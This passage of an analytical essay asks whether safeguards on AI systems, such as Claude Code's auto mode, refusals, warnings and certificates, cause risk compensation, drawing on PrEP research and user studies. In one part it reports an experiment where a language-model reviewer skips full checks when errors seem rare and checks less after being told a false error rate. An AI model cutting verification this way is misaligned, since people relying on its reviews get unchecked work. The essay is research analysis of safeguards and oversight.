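| 200 | 4.8 | 62% |
| 263 | 6.3 | 100% |

Teams and enterprises using auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes to a project), which is the best clue to how much use has grown. If sessions grew by the same proportion, the offset would be about 15%.

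Pull requests are a crude measure of exposure, because one may fix a typo and another may rebuild a payment system. Anthropic also reports that auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption, but the 2.4% rate is per session, so it already includes the extra risk of longer sessions. It leaves out only growth in the number of sessions and any increase in the damage per incident from bolder tasks. If the average serious incident did twice as much damage in auto mode, 1.3 times as many sessions would be enough to cancel the gain.

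### Why the rates may not hold for everyone

The calculation depends most on treating flagged sessions as typical. If the safety systems flag a larger share of auto mode sessions than manual ones, auto mode's advantage shrinks. If they flag 1% of manual sessions and 2% of auto mode sessions, then out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, 6.3 manual sessions and 4.8 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and the break-even point would fall from 2.6 to 1.3. If they flagged 3% of auto mode sessions, 7.2 would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look worse than manual. The shares could differ if, for example, blocked commands draw flags even when no harm follows, which would add harmless sessions to the flagged auto mode group and lower its rate of serious harm. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions graded.

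Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Those who chose it may have been more skilled, or may have kept dangerous work for manual approval. The bias could be in the opposite direction if people chose auto mode for long and difficult jobs. The 25% figure has a similar problem, since a team that already ships a lot of code has more reason to get rid of interruptions.

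Manual approval is also the wrong baseline for some users. Those who used to bypass every prompt gain a check without giving up any supervision, while those who used to read each request closely give up more than the average tester did. The figures do not show how many users of each kind switched.

Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison and used a model to grade the sessions, so an independent repeat would be very useful. But even a perfect comparison of harm rates would not show whether auto mode made people feel safe enough to take more risk. Testing this would require giving everyone the same check, telling a random half that it was running, and comparing the tasks each group then assigned, which nobody did with Claude Code.

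### The drift towards less supervision came first

Users of coding agents were changing their habits before auto mode became the default, just as Danish men's infections began to rise before they started PrEP. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent deploying, configuring or monitoring software rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in this work can reach live systems. The estimated market value of the average task rose by 27% over the same months.

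In a simple before-and-after study, this trend could easily look like an effect of auto mode. At the pace Anthropic reported in June, the share of users with standing permission rules would grow by ten percentage points in ten weeks even without a new safeguard. As with PrEP, the right comparison is with what people would have done otherwise. If they would have bypassed every check, auto mode protects them without reducing supervision. If the trend would soon have levelled off, auto mode could be prolonging it.

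Much of the earlier drift was probably not risk compensation, because people didn't need to feel safe to stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed every action in advance. The paper explains that such users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session. They were saving effort. (The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that begin in bypass mode. But the reports come from people who ran into trouble, so they can't show how risky bypassing is.)

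The companies that Anthropic presents as customers give examples of both patterns. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing all checks. This resembles the men who sought PrEP when their sex lives were already changing. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight and reviews their finished code in the morning, so nobody needs to be awake to stop a mistake. If Nuro would not have left agents running all night without auto mode, the safeguard caused this extra exposure, much as cruise control led drivers to speed up once it was keeping their distance. Nuro wanted auto mode for this overnight work, which may well be worth the added risk.

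### Do people check less when something else has checked first?

Independent experiments come closer to isolating the effect of knowing about a safeguard, though none isolates it completely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another group of 44 learned that the assistant would carry out actions it judged to fit the request and ask about those it was unsure of. An automated review let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 excessive ones.

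Both groups made decisions about the same seven excessive actions. People who decided on every action themselves allowed 40.3% of the excessive ones, and people with the automated review allowed 46.1%. People with the automated review approved six of the seven actions more often. Risk compensation predicts a difference in this direction, but the result is a little surprising because people in the review group had been told that a prompt meant the assistant was unsure.

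The difference could still be due to chance. Treating every decision as independent gives an interval of about −3 to +14 percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because each person made seven decisions. Even if the difference is real, people in the review group may have been reluctant to refuse most of what the assistant asked, rather than feeling protected. Seven of their ten prompts were excessive, compared with seven of eighteen in the other group.

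A larger effect appeared in a third group, whose 35 members first set their own rules on spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. In this group, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. If its members had judged the prompts as the first group did, about 39% would have gone ahead, almost the same as with no rules. After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less than people without them (interval 8 to 32).

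The protection backfired in Yan's study, but the study doesn't show why. If the rules had made people feel safer, they might have reported feeling more in control, but the groups rated their control similarly. The simulation also lasted about eleven minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk.

People also miss errors when code has passed a test they know is limited. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They could submit a task only after it passed automated checks, and the instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the checks missed, and participants fixed only 28 of these 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of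 5.

The experiment had no group that worked without checks, so it cannot show whether participants missed the defects because the work had passed the checks or would have missed them anyway. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the checks had failed on the task just before, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning sign makes people more careful only briefly. An automated check that occasionally blocks something may therefore keep users more alert than one that lets everything through.

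People's reports of their own checking are more reassuring. In the survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), only 15% of code reviewers said they trust AI-written code if its tests pass, and about half said they examine it more strictly than code written by people. Professional reviewers may be more careful than Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, who mostly had intermediate skills and were working on exercises. But the reviewers may also overestimate their own care, as those confident participants did.

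Some features that make an answer look checked can raise trust without making the answer more reliable. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found or because sceptical people check more.

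*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge whether AI answers are true. Showing people relevant passages or an AI-written explanation helped them judge more efficiently without becoming less accurate. But the explanation also led people to rely more on the answers and to trust the AI that produced them. Participants in neither experiment were told that a safeguard had screened the answer, so both experiments are indirect evidence about risk compensation.

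The evidence that people keep checking is weaker. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a university course in which a tutor checked AI-generated study materials and a label told students so. In interviews and feedback, 36 students described the label as a reason to use the materials but not to stop questioning them. The researchers did not measure how much students checked, and they had no comparison group that received the same materials without the label. The tutor had also corrected the materials, so students who checked a little less might have been justified.

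### When checking less is the sensible choice

A reviewer may reasonably stop checking once errors become rare, and more errors can then get through than before. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on a language model reviewing AI-written drafts. A full check took 27 minutes of simulated time. At an error rate of 5%, skipping the check lost an expected 30 minutes, so a full check was just worthwhile, and the model checked every line in 54% of reviews. At 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews.

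Suppose a safeguard cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, and the time lost by leaving errors in falls in proportion, from 30 minutes to 12. A reviewer who used to make a full check now saves 15 minutes overall by skipping it. But a full check caught every error in this test, so the error rate after review rises from zero to 2%. The rational developer likewise gained from safer technology while the risk of disaster went up.

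The outcome is worse when the reviewer is wrong about the error rate. When the researchers told the model that the error rate was 3% but it was actually 30%, the model made about seven fewer lookups per draft, where nine were enough to find every error. Telling it to treat such claims as unverified made almost no difference. These results come from one model and are not direct evidence about people, but they still matter because companies increasingly use AI to review AI's work.

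### Do developers with more safeguards give agents more freedom?

Wu and colleagues surveyed working developers in August and September 2026, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. If safeguards led people to give agents more freedom, developers who used more safeguards would be expected to grant more autonomy. The researchers compared autonomy in each kind of work with the use of each safeguard and found no significant link in any of the 110 combinations. With about 200 people and so many comparisons, the survey could easily have missed a weak link. It also can't show what happened when a particular developer added a safeguard.

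Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents did not supervise them more closely either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problems. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. If a sense of danger does little to make people supervise closely, a safeguard that reduces it may not make them supervise much less. But the developers who know most about incidents may also be those who rely on agents most, and the adjustment may not fully capture that.

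However, many developers expect to delegate more to agents that have safeguards. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Intentions can be a poor guide to behaviour, but they deserve some weight. The share of PrEP users in San Francisco who cut back on condoms was close to the share of French men who had said they might.

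## Do refusals, warnings and safety labels make users trust AI too much?

Most people learn about a chatbot's safeguards only from the refusals and warnings they see. If a chatbot has just refused to explain how to make a poison, its user might assume that the medical advice it gives next has also been checked. That would be a mistake, because a filter for dangerous requests doesn't test whether answers are correct.

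This mistake is different from risk compensation proper because a user who misreads a refusal doesn't intend to take extra risk, although people check less in both cases. An accurate explanation of what the safeguard covers should correct the mistake, but it might not change the behavior of someone who is deliberately trading safety for speed.

### Headlines without a warning

The clearest evidence that people make this kind of inference comes from research on fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) proposed that when a website puts warnings on some false headlines, readers take the lack of a warning as a sign that a headline is true.

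When fact-checkers tag false headlines, readers are right to trust the untagged ones somewhat more. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers examine 40% of them without error. They tag 20 false headlines, which leaves 80 untagged, of which 50 are true. An untagged headline now has a 62.5% chance of being true, up from 50%. But a reader who thinks the checkers examined 80% of the headlines would overestimate that chance at 83% (50 out of 60).

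In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some people, chosen at random, saw six of the false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines had an average rating of 0.220 among people who saw no tags. Among those who saw tags, the average was 0.187 for tagged headlines and 0.229 for untagged false ones. The rise from 0.220 to 0.229 was statistically significant but tiny. Tagging had increased the share of untagged headlines that were true from 50% to 67%, which would have justified a much larger rise. The harm is that untagged false headlines gained credibility along with the true ones.

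The second experiment produced larger effects. Its 1,568 participants all said they would share political content on social media. Some saw a bold "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and everyone said which headlines they would consider sharing.

| Headlines | Nobody sees stamps | Stamped "FALSE" | Unstamped, while others have stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 29.8% | 16.1% | 36.2% |
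| True | 40.9% | none stamped | 44.5% |

Averaged over all the false headlines, stamped and unstamped, the stamps still reduced willingness to share from 29.8% to about 21%. It would have fallen to 19.5% if people had not become more willing to share the unstamped ones, so the implied truth effect offset about 16% of the benefit. If the effects stayed the same size, the stamps would increase willingness to share false headlines overall once fact-checkers caught fewer than about a third of them. Pennycook and colleagues expect real fact-checkers to catch only a small fraction. But readers who knew that would have less reason to trust an unstamped headline, so the implied truth effect should also shrink.

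Another group in the second experiment also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. These stamps made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines, and people became slightly *less* willing to share those than when there were no stamps. This is good evidence that the effect comes from what people infer from a missing stamp. Poor instructions alone don't explain it, because the researchers had told participants that an unstamped headline might be unchecked.

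Both experiments measured what people said they believed or would do, not what they posted. The second replicates the first, but the same team ran both.

### Images without an AI label

A study of labels for AI-generated content is a more independent test, though not an exact repeat. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, who judged whether each post's claim was true. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. A control group saw no labels. The other participants saw "AI-Generated" labels on the AI images, but for some participants a third of the labels were wrong.

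The labels slightly helped people reject false claims that came with AI images. They rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But the groups that saw labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims that came with human-made images (p = 0.002), and less likely to believe *true* claims that came with AI images. Overall, they were marginally worse at telling true claims from false ones.

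This looks like the implied truth effect, but an AI label describes only how an image was made, and a real photograph can still have a false caption. Participants may have misread the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they put AI labels on headlines. The evidence that unlabelled items gain credibility is mixed, and the gain is small where researchers have found it.

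Labels don't always change how much content influences people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that UK adults thought an article was less accurate when it had an AI label. But in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), public policy messages shown to 1,601 Americans were about as persuasive whether the label named an AI model, a human expert or nobody.

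### Warnings on chatbots

Warnings can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. People were randomly assigned to see no banner above the chat, a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, or one of two warnings that it might agree with them even when they were wrong.

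The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The shorter warning about agreement lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their stated likelihood of using it again by 0.15. It had no detectable effect on how convinced they were that they had been in the right (−0.08, interval −0.19 to 0.03) or how willing they were to repair the relationship (0.06, −0.05 to 0.17), though the intervals are consistent with a small benefit. These measures were questionnaire answers, so they don't show whether people later apologised.

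This makes it hard to interpret the many studies that measure only stated trust. People can be swayed by a chatbot even when they say they trust it less, and presumably they can rely on it more without saying they trust it more.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU's rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI could deepen trust, because people form attachments to chatbots they know are artificial. Ibrahim and colleagues' plain banner did not raise trust, which counts against this argument, but their study covered only one short conversation and can't show what happens over months.

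More detailed warnings have larger effects on stated trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied health questions with 500 American adults. A baseline group saw only the usual one-line disclaimer, while the others first read a series of cards describing particular risks, with examples of bad answers. Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among those who read the cards. The cards also shifted people's preferences towards ordinary web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

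Reading about the risks did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot (3.85 with the cards, 3.97 without, not a significant difference). Participants rated the importance of each card before answering the questions about trust, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Because every comparison was with the one-line disclaimer, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer itself raises or lowers trust.

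Warnings that appear during a conversation are closer to the conditions in which an implied truth effect might arise. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that alerts people to risks while they use a chatbot. Participants came to see the chatbot's answers as less correct, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed (−0.07, not significant). Afterwards, 27 of 45 participants described being more cautious or less trusting in chats where the tool was switched off. If they had taken the absence of a warning as reassurance, we would expect the opposite. But they knew the tool was off, so the result doesn't show how they treated unflagged answers when it was on.

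When a language model expresses doubt, it can change what people do as well as what they say. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a model's ordinary advice with advice that carried a disclaimer, had its uncertain parts highlighted, or hinted at the answer without stating it. According to Zhou and colleagues, such measures can reduce reliance on wrong answers, but the effects vary between tasks and users. They also warn that lower trust can lead people to avoid a system altogether and so miss its correct answers.

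Many chatbot answers don't have disclaimers. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 responses from 41 models to questions about mental health care. Of these, 85% recommended seeing a professional, but only 11% stated that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, and only 21% did so when the question was about medication. A patient who sees the disclaimer on one answer and not on the next could reasonably think the second answer more reliable, as readers did with headlines, but none of these experiments tested that.

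### Certificates and seals

A certificate is an explicit statement that somebody has checked the system, so users don't have to infer it. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. Some had a human adviser. The rest had an AI adviser with either no assurance, a certificate from TÜV (a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars), or a mathematical proof that it took the client's preferences into account.

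| AI adviser | Trust (1–5) | Average amount invested | Median amount invested | Sense of understanding the adviser (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 2.95 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.30 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three groups. Tausch and colleagues highlight the higher median for the verified adviser, but a test based on ranks found no significant difference (p = 0.42), so this could easily be chance. The only clear difference was that people with the verified adviser felt they understood it better than people with no assurance did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a false sense of understanding can make people rely more on AI advice. If that happened here, the effect was too weak to detect reliably in the amounts invested.

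The amount invested is closer to behaviour than a trust rating is, but the money was imaginary. The researchers also told participants that the certificate did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. Companies that advertise a seal are unlikely to say this, so their customers might respond more strongly.

Other studies of seals have produced conflicting results. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, although trust rose among people who trusted the organisation behind the seal. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that labels raised both stated trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Zhou and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2026. In Pfeuffer's, labels increased trust and people's intention to use AI products. In the other, certificates raised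 trust before people had used a system and made them less vigilant. That loss of vigilance is the closest of these findings to risk compensation, though Zhou and colleagues add that the effect depended on people's experience of using the system.

Safety measures can increase trust without making it excessive. For example, if only reliable systems can earn a certificate, people should trust certified systems more. To show that people trust a system too much, a study has to compare how much they rely on it with how often it is right.

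### Do refusals make the other answers look better?

Nahar and colleagues tested this directly with 599 Americans. Each person saw a chatbot respond to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. In one group, the chatbot answered every question. In the others, it said it couldn't answer two or four of them, with or without giving a reason. Half of the answers it gave were false.

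People rated the answers the chatbot gave as about equally accurate whether it had refused none, two or four of the questions (p = 0.79), and their ratings of how confident it seemed were also about the same. The study therefore found no sign that refusals made the chatbot look careful, although it had enough participants to detect fairly small effects.

This is evidence that people don't make the inference, but the experiment gave them little reason to make it. When fact-checkers tag false headlines, the untagged ones are more likely to be true. In this experiment, refusals replaced true and false answers in equal numbers, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. Someone who judged the chatbot by its answers would have been right to ignore its refusals. People might also respond differently to a chatbot that refuses because a request is dangerous, since that refusal is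 a sign of a safeguard, while "unable to answer" may just look like ignorance. The participants also only gave ratings, with no decision to make and nothing to lose by believing a false answer.

No study described here tests whether refusals *on safety grounds* make people rely more on the answers a chatbot does give. A small experiment could. Two groups would make the same two borderline requests to a chatbot, such as asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The chatbot would refuse one group on safety grounds and give the other harmless answers. Everyone would then ask the same ordinary question, such as one about a tax rule, and receive the same wrong answer. They could act on it at once or give up a small part of their payment to check it, and would earn a bonus only if they got the question right.

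The experiment would measure the share of each group that acted on the wrong answer without checking it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, it would need about 390 people per group. Another group could see the refusals plus a note that the chatbot screens for danger, not accuracy. If the note removed the extra reliance, people had probably assumed from the refusals that the chatbot also screened for accuracy. Repeating the experiment with a correct answer would also be useful, because a warning or refusal that makes people check everything has a drawback too.

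### Users who go elsewhere

Refusals may also send people to other systems. People in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when refusals were common. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes refusals without a reason as especially frustrating.

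Users' frustration with refusals is only weak evidence that they leave. Nahar and colleagues found no overall difference in how people rated the chatbots that refused and the one that never did. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty clearly preferred the one that always answered. None of these experiments gave people a second chatbot to switch to. A company that fears losing users may also relax its restrictions, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, so frustration might have an effect without users leaving.

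Suppose a safeguard blocks 90 harmful requests, and 30 of the people who made them get what they wanted from a system with weaker safeguards. The offset is 33%, even though nobody feels safer or has misread a refusal. This displacement can't exceed 100% if only the blocked requests move and the other system's answers do no more harm than the first system's would have. It could exceed 100% if people also took their ordinary questions to the less guarded system and got worse answers there.

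A warning can also move users to a safer source. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study who came to prefer web search for medical questions might end up reading a health agency's advice or a stranger's post on Reddit. The study did not track which they read, so we don't know whether the warning protected them.

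## Should safeguards be withheld, hidden or paired with limits?

In HIV prevention, fear of risk compensation became an argument against offering the protection at all. Michael Weinstein, president of the AIDS Healthcare Foundation in Los Angeles, called the HIV-prevention drug PrEP a "party drug". According to MedCity News' *President of the L.A.-based AIDS Foundation is not a fan*, he also called it "a public health disaster in the making", and the foundation advertised against it in gay newspapers across the United States.

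Many people shared this worry, though few were as blunt about it. A 2015 medical editorial asked why countries were still waiting to provide PrEP. Rojas Castro and colleagues describe a reply which said that decision-makers lacked information on "normative aspects", including people's own responsibility to use a condom. By then trials had shown that the drug worked, and the World Health Organization had recommended it. *Barriers to uptake and use of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP)* reports interviews in Scotland in which many participants thought that *other* people would give up condoms, and participants generally hoped that PrEP would be provided under strict conditions.

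Some opponents objected instead that providing PrEP expresses approval of risky behaviour. aidsmap's *Should pre-exposure prophylaxis be rationed or targeted?* compares this to arguments against needle exchanges. Evidence about condom use can't refute this objection, which would apply even if nobody's behaviour changed.

### Did the fear delay PrEP?

Von Schreeb and colleagues think that concern about risk compensation may have held back PrEP programmes. *HIV preexposure prophylaxis and condomless sex* (Calabrese, Underhill and Mayer, 2017) suggests that the controversy over condoms slowed uptake. Few doctors prescribed the drug in its early years. In a survey of infectious disease doctors in the United States and Canada, reported by POZ, three-quarters supported PrEP but only 9% had prescribed it, and risk compensation was among their concerns. According to Infection Control Today, about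 100,000 of the estimated 1.1 million Americans at risk of HIV used PrEP in 2017.

None of these sources measures how much of the delay was due to the fear, and other factors may have contributed. A third of American primary care providers had not heard of PrEP in 2015. In England, The Pharmaceutical Journal reported concerns about condom use while NHS England was disputing whether it had to pay for the drug.

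In *Prevention paradox*, Calabrese, Earnshaw and colleagues (2018) tested how a patient's plans for condom use affect willingness to prescribe PrEP. They asked 111 American medical students about six imaginary male patients, all at high risk of HIV. The table shows the share of students who were very or extremely likely to prescribe it.

| Patient's condom use | One partner, with untreated HIV | Several partners of unknown HIV status |
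|---|---|---|
| Uses condoms and will continue | 93% | 86% |
| Doesn't use condoms and won't start | 53% | 45% |
| Uses condoms but plans to stop | 27% | 28% |

Fear of risk compensation could explain the last row, but not the middle one. A man who never uses condoms can't use them less, so PrEP would lower his risk of HIV with little chance that riskier behavior would offset the benefit. About half of the students were still unwilling to prescribe it to such a man.

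The students' values probably played a part. When asked which reasons for stopping condoms on PrEP were acceptable, 69% accepted trying to conceive, 23% intimacy and 14% pleasure, although the reason doesn't change the risk. The students judged hypothetical cases, and only 13% of those invited completed the survey, so practising doctors may behave differently.

### Is the added risk a cost or a benefit?

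*Beyond "getting drugs into bodies"* argues that opponents of PrEP judged it by the wrong outcome, because PrEP is meant to prevent HIV and does so at least as well as condoms when people take it correctly. Many of those at highest risk weren't using condoms anyway, so refusing them PrEP would leave them exposed to HIV as well as to other infections.

A more radical reply is that sex without condoms can be one of PrEP's benefits. Julia Marcus, quoted by Infection Control Today, argues that PrEP can enable the intimacy and pleasure that are part of sexual health, and that worries about risk compensation do not justify withholding it. In *Prioritising the values of potential users*, Traeger, Krakower and colleagues (2023) object that American guidelines treat changes in sexual behaviour as an adverse effect, even though users may want them. For some people, less anxiety and more intimacy are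 the main reasons to take the drug.

Part of this applies to AI. If an automated check lets a company run coding agents overnight, the extra work is a benefit, and counting only the extra risk would be as one-sided as counting only STIs. The point about people who already take risks also applies, since users who had turned off every approval prompt are in the same position as men who never used condoms.

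The reply fails where other people bear the harm. A patient who takes PrEP and uses condoms less often accepts much of the added risk himself, though his partners share it. The victims of a riskier AI model are mostly strangers who had no say in its release, so the company's gain can't justify their loss in the way that a patient's pleasure can justify a risk to himself.

But if extra risk-taking offsets less than 100% of the safeguard's benefit, strangers as a group are usually still safer with it. The potential harm to them is therefore a reason to control what the company does after adding the safeguard, not to withhold it.

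### When would withholding a safeguard make sense?

Anyone who wants to withhold a safeguard because of risk compensation has to show that the extra risk-taking offsets more than 100% of the safety benefit. Even that isn't enough if the added use is worth more than the added harm, or if limiting use would preserve the safeguard's benefit.

Risk compensation came nowhere near cancelling the protection PrEP gave in PROUD, which would have taken about a sevenfold rise in exposure. *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation* (2017) modelled the effect on a whole population and found that compensation was unlikely to change the course of the HIV epidemic. It could even help, because men who take more risk become eligible for PrEP and more of them then use it. But compensation is more likely to increase HIV where supply or funding falls short of demand, because men then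 take the extra risk without getting the extra protection.

A company could test an AI safeguard by adding it to a random half of accounts and counting serious incidents in each half over several months. It should count incidents per account rather than per session, weight them by damage, and count harm to outsiders separately.

The number of incidents needed depends on how badly the safeguard backfires. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with two groups of equal size and independent incidents:

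| True effect of the safeguard on total harm | Incidents needed without it | Incidents needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | about 25 | about 50 |
| Raises it by 10% | about 1,650 | about 1,800 |

A company with millions of users could collect these numbers for deleted files or bad code. If it gave a new safeguard to some users before others, as PROUD did with PrEP, it would not have to deny anyone a proven protection. The comparison would still not detect changes that affect both groups, such as an earlier release of the next model.

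Nobody can run this test for catastrophes, because they have to be prevented before any occur, so the case for withholding safeguards rests on theory. The calculation for a single developer does produce offsets above 100%, but only if fear makes the developer deploy much less than it could, and the size of the offset depends heavily on the formula. This theoretical result is a weak reason to withhold a protection whose direct effect engineers can measure.

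Withholding a safeguard also uses danger to deter people from taking risks. A steel spike on every steering wheel would surely make people drive more carefully, but it would kill those who crashed anyway.

### Can a safeguard work if nobody knows about it?

Since visibility is one of Hedlund's conditions for compensation, a company might add a safeguard quietly, so that users stay as careful as before.

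Hiding a safeguard could keep some users from taking more risk because of it, but not the developer, who installs it and knows about it. It therefore wouldn't change the developer's decisions about release dates and access, where risk compensation could do the most damage. Users would also keep making checks that were no longer worth their time. And engineers who bypass every prompt, who are among those who most need the safeguard, will switch to an automated check only if someone tells them it exists.

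Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out that a safeguard is weak. In the single-developer calculation, the worst outcome came when the developer overestimated its safety work, and outside criticism is one way to correct that mistake.

Two American state laws now limit how much large developers can keep to themselves. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main duties:

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
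|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

The New York duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The duties don't obviously require a company to tell every user about every filter, but a company could hardly keep its main protections secret while publishing a framework that relies on them.

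Disclosure might encourage some risk compensation if a good-looking framework reassures customers or regulators. The remedy is to state what the safeguard does not cover. Some PrEP users told researchers that the possibility of another infection reminded them of the drug's limits, according to Rojas Castro and colleagues. A coding tool could similarly state that its check looks for destructive commands and doesn't test whether the code is correct. Whether such a note would keep people reviewing the code is untested.

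The incident reports will eventually help researchers, though compulsory reporting will probably raise the recorded count by itself, as regular testing did for STIs.

### Adding monitoring, a cap or liability

The Danish PrEP programme paired an HIV-prevention drug with STI tests every three to six months and advice on safer sex at the start and at follow-up visits. It did not require users to use condoms in order to get the drug.

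Regular testing can make up for riskier behaviour because it gives infections less time to spread. Suppose an infection without symptoms lasts six months if untreated. Testing every three months finds it after six weeks on average, a quarter of that time. If treatment follows at once, a man could have up to four times as many partners without passing on more infections than he would have without testing. Real tests miss some cases and treatment takes time, but *HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis for female sex workers* cites models of men who have sex with men in which regular STI services may also limit the spread.

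Monitoring an AI system helps most when someone can still stop or reverse the damage. If an agent starts deleting the wrong files, finding out within a minute is much better than finding out the next morning. Monitoring helps much less once a model's weights are public or stolen data has been sold, because nobody can take those back.

A cap on capability limits exposure directly. In the single-developer example, safety work doubled from 2 to 4, and the developer responded by tripling capability. The table shows what happens if a regulator improves safety by the same amount but also caps capability.

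| Safety work | Cap on capability | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Developer's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | None | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.56 |

A cap of 1.5 lowers the developer's expected value by only 9%, but raises the chance of survival from 0.47 to 0.69. The last units of capability add little for the developer because the extra danger cancels most of their value. The developer and the public both do better than in the first row.

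Real caps are harder to design, because capability and reach have no single measure. A company limited to a certain number of users could give each of them a more powerful agent. A cap on one company may also let its rivals take over the market. The evidence for caps is theoretical, since none of the eleven protections compared earlier came with an outside limit on how people could respond.

Liability leaves the company free to choose but makes it pay for harm to others. Suppose a wider release would earn the company 10 and cause strangers an expected loss of 15. The company would go ahead without liability but not with full liability. If the expected loss were 5, it would go ahead either way, and the gain would exceed the harm. Liability therefore discourages extra risk-taking only when it does more harm than good.

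Legal liability works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns and courts may be unable to trace an injury to one model. Insurance can also create moral hazard, weakening the company's incentive to prevent harm because the insurer covers part of the loss.

### When weak safety rules reduce safety

A regulator could instead require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, shows how such a rule can lower safety when two companies share the work. A maker builds a general-purpose AI system, and an adapter turns it into a product for, say, hospitals. The model has four steps:

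1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the maker, the adapter or both.
2. The maker invests in the system's performance and safety.
3. The adapter adds to both. It can't go below the level the maker reached.
4. The companies share the revenue, which rises with performance and safety.

In the simplest example they split the revenue equally, and each company's profit from safety is

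profit from safety = ½ × final safety − (own contribution)²

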